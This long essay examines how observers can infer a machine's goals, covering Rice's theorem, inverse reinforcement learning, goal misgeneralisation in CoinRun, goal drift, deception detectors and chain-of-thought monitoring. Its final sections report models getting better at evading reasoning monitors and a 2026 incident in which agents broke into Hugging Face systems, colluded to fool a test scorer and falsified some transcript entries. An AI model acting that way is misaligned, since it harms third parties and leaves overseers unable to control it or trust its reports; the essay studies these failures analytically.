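Experiments on a machine's internal states show how it chooses its moves at the time of the experiment. Turing's 1947 remark was about a machine that had changed, and he thought an observer would have to admit that it was still doing worthwhile calculations. Anyone who says that the route machine is *still* looking for the mark is comparing two versions of its table, which can match in some respects and differ in others.

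### What stays the same

Under the strictest comparison, two tables are the same if they output the same instruction for every input, where an input is everything the machine can detect about the grid. Programmers usually want this kind of match when they speed up a program. A table that looks up its moves could match one that works them out.

A looser comparison allows different outputs if they achieve the same goal. Suppose the mark is three squares to the right of the counter and two squares above it, with no walls. There are ten shortest routes. The original table might always move the counter right first, and the rewritten table might always move it up first, but both get it to the mark in five moves.

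Before relying on the machine somewhere new, people usually also need to know whether it would keep the goal in circumstances that neither version has encountered.

A modified system can produce the same outputs as before and still fail to reach its goal. If a table of instructions steers a counter to a mark and somebody swaps the wires for left and right, the table gives the same instructions but the counter misses the mark. A machine that recovers from the swap keeps its goal by changing its outputs. Reaching the same goal by other means does not guarantee that a machine will keep that goal in new circumstances. A table that always steers the counter to the top right-hand corner would reach the mark while it was there, perhaps by new routes, but would miss it once the mark moved.

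Users who let the machine rewrite its table to find better routes can't require its outputs to stay the same, so they need another standard, which should stay fixed. Suppose they instead compare each new table only with the one before it, and accept it if it still solves 99 per cent of the grids its predecessor solved. Each change looks harmless, but after 69 of them the machine might solve only half of the grids it originally solved.

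### Proof and testing

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. If an engineer had a checker that could tell whether any given table brings the counter to the mark on every grid that has a route, the engineer could use it to tell whether any program *Q* stops. The engineer would write a table that first runs *Q*, ignores the result, and then follows the original route-finding procedure. This table always succeeds if *Q* stops, and never moves the counter if *Q* runs for ever. But an argument that goes back to Turing's work of 1936 shows that no procedure can tell whether a program stops for all programs.

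Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular table. In the original table, each move lowers the number on the counter's square by one, and only the mark has the number 0, so a counter that starts on a square numbered *n* reaches the mark after *n* moves. This proof covers grids of every size. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. An engineer who cares only about 5-by-5 grids could run a frozen table on all 5 billion or so situations, although the same approach is hopeless for 10-by-10 grids.

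The designer could let the machine adopt a new table only when it comes with a proof that the counter will still arrive. The machine would then reject some good tables because it couldn't prove they worked. A proof also covers only the stated property, under the stated assumptions. A proof that the counter will arrive doesn't show that it will take a short route, and the proof no longer applies if someone has swapped the wires.

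Without a proof, the engineer can test the table on a random sample of grids. Suppose it succeeds on all 300 grids tested. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

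This limit applies only to grids from the same source as the sample. If the mark is in the corner on 999 grids out of 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no exception, so a machine that always goes to the corner would probably pass. The result would be correct, because the machine's failure rate on such grids is below 1 per cent. But the test puts no limit on its failure rate for a new set of grids with the mark somewhere else.

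### Many goals for one pattern of behaviour

Testing measures how often the counter reaches the mark. Inferring the machine's goal is a different problem, which computer scientists call *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has a number attached to it, called a reward, and a program learns to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the actions and try to infer the rewards.

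Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that would make a given policy the best one. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward for being in state *s*, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduce the value of later rewards. If the policy leads from *s* to *s*′, the long-run value of *s* is

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′).

When each move has only one possible result, a policy is optimal if it always moves to a state whose *V* is at least as high as that of any other state it could have moved to. If the reward is zero everywhere, every *V* is zero, so every policy meets this condition and none is better than another.

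Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose the counter is in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, where it always moves right and then stays on C. Let γ be 0.9. If only C has a reward, of 1, the values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10, so moving right is best. If B also has a reward, of 0.5, the values are 8.55, 9.5 and 10, and moving right is still best. We therefore can't tell from the counter's moves whether it has a reward for B. But if someone blocks the way to C, a system with a reward for B will stay there, while one with a reward only for C will have no preference between A and B.

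Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much such experiments can achieve. Some ambiguity is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so it would be pointless to ask which are the real ones. A reward of zero in every state also fits the result of every experiment. The remaining ambiguity, like that about square B, arises because a single environment doesn't distinguish the candidate rewards. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to can remove this remaining ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reached a similar result for agents that choose better actions more often but not always, using either sufficiently different environments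 or the same environment with two values of γ.

Amin and Singh's result assumes that the system acts optimally in every environment the experimenter devises, which a frozen route machine with swapped wires doesn't do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy π must find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π, and such a planner exists for every reward function.

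One would hope that the simplest pair is the right one. For the route machine, the sensible pair is a desire to reach the mark and a planner that finds short routes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe some rivals:

- The machine wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever it wants.
- The machine wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and its planner takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
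- The machine wants to stay away from the mark, and its planner always does the worst thing for its own goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. A short program can work out the policy from any pair that fits, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first two rivals are easy to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The third differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, and nobody has settled what that means.

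Someone who only wants to predict the counter can ignore the third rival, since it predicts the same moves as the sensible pair in every experiment. It matters to someone who wants to build a faster machine with the same goal, because the two pairs would require opposite machines. It also makes it harder to judge whether a modified machine still has the same goal. If the rewritten machine takes longer routes than before, we could say that it has kept its goal and become worse at planning, or that it plans as well as ever and now prefers long routes. We can't tell which description is right from its moves alone.

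Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add a "normative assumption" about what the agent wants or how well it plans, because no observation could supply one. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. For a machine, the assumption could come from the designer's intention or the machine's training history, as the teleological accounts would suggest.

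### What past behaviour reveals about new settings

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how large this uncertainty is. They assume that the system has a model of the world, that it does what is best according to that model, and that it has learned the true effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it.

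In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients who fall into five equally common types. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures both, and treatment 0 cures one. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients taking a drug that gives everybody good blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Treatment 1 might therefore cure a fraction of patients between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 a fraction between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The system's model must contain some value for this advantage, but every value in the range fits the system's record, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

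More relevant experience narrows the range. If nine patients in ten had had good blood pressure from the start, with the same cure rates among them, treatment 1 would cure at least 0.9 of the new patients. Treatment 0 would cure at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could be sure the system wouldn't choose it. Bellot and colleagues give a general test for exactly when the record is enough to rule out a decision. They also prove that if the system learns that something has changed, but nothing about how, the record can't rule out any decision.

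These calculations assume that the observer knows what the system values. If the system instead values a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover, the guaranteed range for the advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. Bellot and colleagues allow for every model that fits the record, however strange. An engineer with good reason to expect an ordinary model could predict more, but that reason would have to come from outside the record.

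### Keeping the skill and changing the goal

A goal other than the intended one may fit every training case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". If the system then pursues that other goal skilfully in new cases, researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*. This differs from an ordinary failure, in which the system can no longer do anything sensible, and from a badly chosen reward, which would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

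Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained network still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

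A system can often reach a goal without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, describes a network trained on 100,000 levels that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random. The network mostly collected coins that were in its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the small difference may be due only to the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

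To find out what the network was aiming for instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. So its goal, as far as its moves showed, was to go right rather than to reach the wall. Training also used a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the coin's presence did not noticeably change them. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training, so it is awkward to speak of the system as having acquired a single goal.

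Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system gets little reward in a new setting, but a goal explains its moves better than a fixed rule does. They tried the definition on paths they constructed across a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 0.0674 for a path that got stuck because its starting point had changed. It quickly becomes impractical for larger problems.

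*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check that would also work for the route machine. It tests the system in cases where the real goal and the suspected substitute call for different behaviour, and scores each run against both. If the counter rarely reaches the moved mark but nearly always reaches the corner, the machine has kept its skill but is using it to pursue a different goal. If the counter reaches neither, the machine has probably lost the skill. The check works only for substitutes that somebody has thought of.

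More varied training often prevents the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. Rohin Shah and others found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But no single amount of variety is enough in every case. When Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese near the top right-hand corner of a maze, it kept relying on the corner until they placed the cheese within quite a large region.

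In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze, then retrained copies of them to reach a different object. Afterwards they offered each network pairs of objects, many of them new to it, in 100 mazes per pair.

The retrained networks' choices were fairly consistent, even when neither object on offer matched the second training object. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network. For 89.73 per cent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. Features of the *first* object kept some of their attraction after the retraining, even when the second object didn't share them. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a good deal. These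 networks often ended up with a mixture of the old goal and the new one, so asking which of the two a network had was too simple.

Their networks usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in another maze, where a network trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Either choice was consistent with the training, and the two results suggest that the substitute goal a network learns depends on details that few designers would think to check.

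### Substitutes and drift in language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have since looked for related failures in language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which it could search the web, and 500 mathematical problems, for which it could run a program. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. In one experiment, they gave every factual question a tag that looked like a reference to a web index.

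They then added the cue to mathematical problems. On a set of school-level problems that the model had not trained on, it searched the web 0.9 per cent of the time without the tag and 40.1 per cent with it. The share of correct answers fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent, so anyone marking only the answers would have missed the effect. A model trained without cues searched only 1.4 percentage points more often when the tag was present.

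The model was still solving the problem, so this is not quite the CoinRun failure. But it had learned to decide when to use a tool from a cue that had no bearing on whether the tool was needed. Yang and colleagues eliminated the effect by subtracting reward for each tool use that another language model judged unnecessary. They also found that attaching cues suggesting computer code to the mathematical problems did not lead to needless programming on factual questions. The model had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at the mathematics, and they conclude that only a well-learned skill became tied to an irrelevant cue. This explanation is plausible but depends mainly on a comparison of two tasks. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since cues that suggested code raised the rate of searching by at most 3.5 points even when they accompanied the factual questions.

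Langosco and colleagues had seen a network treat a means as an end more thoroughly. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. GPT-OSS-20B's visits to useless keys look similar, although nobody had trained it on those grids. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions.

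A language model's goal may also change during use, with no change to its weights. In a *Technical Report* on "goal drift", Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. All the models they evaluated drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under adversarial pressure. They also found evidence that the models became more inclined to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the record grew, in some cases to more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). Freezing the weights, as the engineer froze the route machine's table, would not prevent this, because the growing record helps determine the next action.

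### Unfamiliar methods and breakdowns

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take a new method for a breakdown. Turing wrote in 1950 that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do something we couldn't make sense of or would regard as completely random. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, and doesn't lead to "random behaviour, or to pointless repetitive loops". He didn't explain how an observer could tell a useful departure from a useless one.

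Random-looking behavior is poor evidence that a system has broken down. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, although the program followed its rules exactly. He also thought that a learning machine should probably contain a random element, because random search can be useful. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and the only answer is 81. Someone who tries 51, 52 and so on finds it at the thirty-first attempt, while someone who picks numbers at random, without keeping track of earlier picks, needs about 149 attempts on average. The orderly method is better here, but it could waste a lot of time on a problem with a long stretch of useless candidates. The random search is still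 directed at a goal, because it stops at 81 and would stop at a different number if the condition were different.

The engineer can look for the same dependence in a counter that seems to wander. If it reaches the mark sooner than one that moves at random, and still does after someone moves the mark, the wandering is probably part of a method. If the table uses random numbers, the engineer can also supply a different sequence. The counter should then take different routes but reach the mark about as often.

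Suppose instead that the counter keeps circling the same four squares. The engineer can compare complete records of the machine's memory at the start of two laps without understanding either record. If the records are identical, the machine will circle forever, provided that the table is frozen, the grid stays the same and the machine uses no random numbers. If they differ, the machine may be working out a route or only counting its laps. The Sokoban networks circled at the start of a level because this gave them more time to compute. To check whether the route machine circles for a similar reason, the engineer could give it extra computing time before its first move and see whether it then circles less and still reaches the mark.

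## Whether it matters that designers cannot read the procedure

An engineer can test a circling machine in this way without understanding any of its table. In 1950, Turing considered machines whose makers can't explain how they work, and he did not think the makers' ignorance counted against the machines. Some people would still hesitate to say that such a machine has a purpose.

### Makers, teachers and Lovelace

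In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had to decide which machines could take his test. He wanted to permit every engineering technique, admit machines whose engineers can't satisfactorily describe how they work because the method was "largely experimental", and exclude human beings born in the usual way. A person grown from a single skin cell would meet all three conditions, but Turing didn't want to call growing one "building a thinking machine", so he admitted only digital computers. That restriction still admits machines whose engineers can't explain them, since a digital computer can run a program that nobody understands. What the engineers know can't affect the result, because the judge sees only the replies.

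Turing also expected a learning machine's teacher to know little about what went on inside it, though he thought the teacher could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Programmers normally try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, which he knew was difficult. He estimated that about sixty people might need fifty years to write a program that could do well in the test. Teaching seemed quicker, but it would leave the teacher knowing little about the machine's workings, just as parents know little about what happens in a child's brain.

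The best-known objection came from Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing noted that she did not write that it can do *only* this, though people often quote her as if she had. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had not ruled out a machine that learns, but had no evidence that the Engine could be one. Turing argued that the Engine could have imitated a learning machine, given enough storage and speed.

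With "only" added, the objection confuses the claim that a computer obeys its instructions with the claim that whoever wrote them knows what they will lead to. The first is true, even of instructions that change other instructions, but the second doesn't follow from it. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't calculated carefully enough. He blamed the view that machines can't surprise us on the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The designer of the route machine ordered every change to its table by writing the procedure that makes the changes, yet might not recognise any of them. Surprise alone proves little, since a fault such as a loose wire can also surprise people. But Lovelace's remark gives no reason to think that a machine stops pursuing a goal when its designer can no longer follow what it is doing.

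### What exactly nobody knows

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if, roughly, the person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to understanding it. Not knowing one relevant thing is enough, so two people who both find a machine opaque may be ignorant of different things.

When a company keeps its network's weights secret, outsiders don't know the system's parts. The company's own engineers know every weight but usually don't know the algorithm. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write down a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described modern systems much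 as Turing described the work of his experimental engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed" when the company released its language model GPT-6 Astra.

An engineer can also know the algorithm without knowing why it succeeds. Suppose she deciphers the rewritten table and finds that its only rule is to keep a wall on the right. In a maze whose passages are one square wide and whose walls all join the outer edge, this rule takes the counter down every passage, so it always finds the mark. But if a block of walls is separate from the rest, a counter that starts beside the block may circle it forever. If she knows only the rule, she has no reason to expect this, even after deciphering the whole table.

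### Does a purpose need a maker who understands?

One could argue that an artefact has only the purposes people give it, and that people can't give a purpose to a procedure they don't understand. A watchmaker knows what each wheel is for because she put it there to do that job. Nobody put any line in the rewritten table to do a particular job, so on this view the table works only by luck.

This requirement is too strict for makers. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody showed how it works until the pharmacologist John Vane did in 1971. The tablets were for relieving pain all that time, and their makers knew both what the tablets were meant to do and that they did it. The route machine's designer knows the same about the table. It would also be odd if a machine lost its purpose because the only person who understood it forgot how it worked.

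The argument is stronger against the parts, because the designer can't find a faulty line by comparing it with a plan. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine outputs something false, such as "0 = 1". Designers who can't read a procedure may not be able to tell which step went wrong, but they can still see that "0 = 1" is false or that the counter has missed the mark.

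Designers have the final say on what they meant a machine to do, but they can be wrong about what it is now steering towards. An outsider who moves the mark and sees where the counter goes may know more about that than they do.

An animal's purposes don't seem to depend on anyone understanding how the animal works. No one designed mice, and people knew that mice were after cheese long before anyone knew about neurons. Most accounts of purpose fit this, because they refer to a system's behaviour, causes or history and not to what anybody knows about them. The exceptions make a goal relative to an observer, as Orseau and colleagues do. But animals show only that a purpose can exist when nobody can read the procedure behind it, not that people can recognise one as easily in a machine. Before we watch a particular mouse, we already know a lot about mice, including that they have to eat. We know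 nothing comparable about a table produced last week.

The designers' inability to read the procedure therefore seems to weaken the evidence for a purpose without removing the purpose. Suppose two engineers have both watched the counter reach the mark 300 times, but only one of them can read the table. She sees that the system looks up the mark's position, so she can rule out the possibility that it always heads for the corner. Her colleague has to move the mark to find that out, and he needs a new test for every other explanation he thinks of. Until he runs them, he knows little about what the system would aim for on a grid unlike any he has tried.

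### Why a dog is easier than a language model

This problem arises in testing deception detectors for language models. Such a detector would warn people that a model was trying to mislead them, ideally before its behaviour gave it away. To test one, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Labelling these requires claims about what the model believes and is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that for current language models such claims are hard to make at best and may be underdetermined.

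They begin by classifying deception in animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

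The stick insect also shows why teleological function isn't enough here. On any theory that explains functions by selection, its camouflage is *for* deceiving predators, but the insect need not be trying to deceive anything.

If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, the model is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Other cases are less clear because a model, unlike a dog, readily takes on a character described to it. When a prompt puts a model in a story that encourages lying, its lies may show an intention to mislead or only obedience to an instruction to act a part. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest. Smith and colleagues compare the properties of models that complicate such judgements with those of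 animals, and find beliefs and intentions particularly hard to attribute in simple conversations.

Researchers can change a single detail of a prompt, such as what the user appears to know, and run the model again from the same starting point. This is an advantage over studying a dog, which remembers the last experiment. Smith and colleagues recommend changing prompts in this way to distinguish habits from plans.

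### A log of beliefs and goals

If engineers could read a system's beliefs and goals directly, they would depend less on guessing which experiments to run. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making this possible as a research aim. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the counter is on the mark". A system could believe a proposition or desire that it be true, and these are different attitudes. A route machine that believed this proposition would stop, but one that believed it was false and had it as a goal would set off. Researchers who found only that the concepts "counter" and "mark" were active couldn't tell whether the machine was about to stop or set off. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* would be active in a system whether it represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

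*Propositional interpretability* means explaining a system by such attitudes. Chalmers's ideal is a *thought log*, a running list of the system's most relevant attitudes. His example for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Fuller logs would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The system wouldn't need a mind, because Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, such as a thermostat representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming at 70.

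The philosopher David Lewis raised a similar problem in 1974 when he asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person. Engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network, but they lack a theory for inferring beliefs and desires from those facts. Chalmers says that many existing theories rely on the information a state carries, or on how the system uses it, and that neither seems enough by itself. What a state stands for may also depend on the system's surroundings. A complete record of the route machine's memory might not show whether a stored position stands for the mark or for the corner where the mark usually is.

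Present methods reveal little about a network's goals. To train a probe that reads the state of an Othello board from a network's activity, researchers need boards on which they already know where the pieces are. A probe for goals would need cases in which they already know the network's goal, which is the same labelling problem that a deception detector has. Another method, the *sparse autoencoder*, re-encodes a model's activity so that only a few of many possible features are active at once. In one study of an Anthropic language model, around 100 of 34 million features were active at a time, and one feature responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers don't have to list the concepts in advance, but the method is much better at finding concepts than at showing whether the model believes or wants something. Any log would also be hard to establish because several algorithms may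 fit the same network. Chalmers calls thought logging a long-term project.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. These steps may mention goals, so Chalmers thinks they could, in the best case, serve as a kind of thought log. But he cites experiments in which chains of thought contained false claims about why a model had given an answer, and he expects them to leave out a lot. In 2025 Smith and colleagues accepted written reasoning as a sound basis for labelling the behaviour of current models, but warned that it might not be enough in future.

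OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is better able to control its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from more than 13,000 test tasks. When researchers told the models to modify their reasoning, and the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

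These results mostly concern what the model can do when asked. OpenAI obtained much of its evidence by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in its reasoning. Overall, it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It still concluded that researchers need ways of checking a model's aims that don't rely on its chain of thought. At the launch, Pachocki acknowledged that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

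The trend has continued. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and accepts that effective monitoring depends on it.

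If a model is less likely to mention its aims in its reasoning, finding no mention of cheating is weaker evidence that it isn't aiming to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is aiming to cheat. A model with this aim mentions it in its reasoning 80 per cent of the time, and a model without it never does. If the reasoning doesn't mention cheating, the chance that the model is aiming to cheat falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2 per cent. If a model with this aim mentions it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8 per cent.

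An explicit plan is much better evidence of a goal than no stated plan, especially if the model then carries it out. Researchers could test it further by editing the plan and checking whether the model's actions change to match, as experimenters did with the internal plans of Sokoban networks.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

During a July 2026 test of their computer security skills, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in was outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions.

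Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. After six days at OpenAI, they wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

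The investigation relied on two main sets of records. One held more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had left for each other on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw chain of thought from one agent's run. Greenblatt said the investigation would have been much harder without the written reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

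The records support the investigators' interpretation fairly well. By 10 July, most of the messages concerned ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions. They also thought the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI hadn't included such a check. Someone who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to make sense of many of them.

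Each agent's ultimate goal is less clear. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised it as unethical but thought it would be useful to the group, and that they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents described this as "sacrificing" themselves. However, agents recruiting volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, and at least one recruiter argued that the volunteer had no score to lose. The sacrifice may therefore have been smaller than it sounds, which would make it weaker evidence of concern for the group.

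Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was uncertain. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The records also lacked a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was minor. The agents didn't seem to try to tamper with their written reasoning, which makes it more credible, but the investigators didn't know why they hadn't.

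The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, and the agreed scope excluded how training had led to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that outside experts need to run the models and analyse the training data to find the motives behind such incidents. With access to the main model, the investigators could have set up a sealed copy of the test and let the agents choose between a file of solutions and a description of the scorer. If the agents had usually chosen the description, that would have been more direct evidence of their goal than their own account of it.
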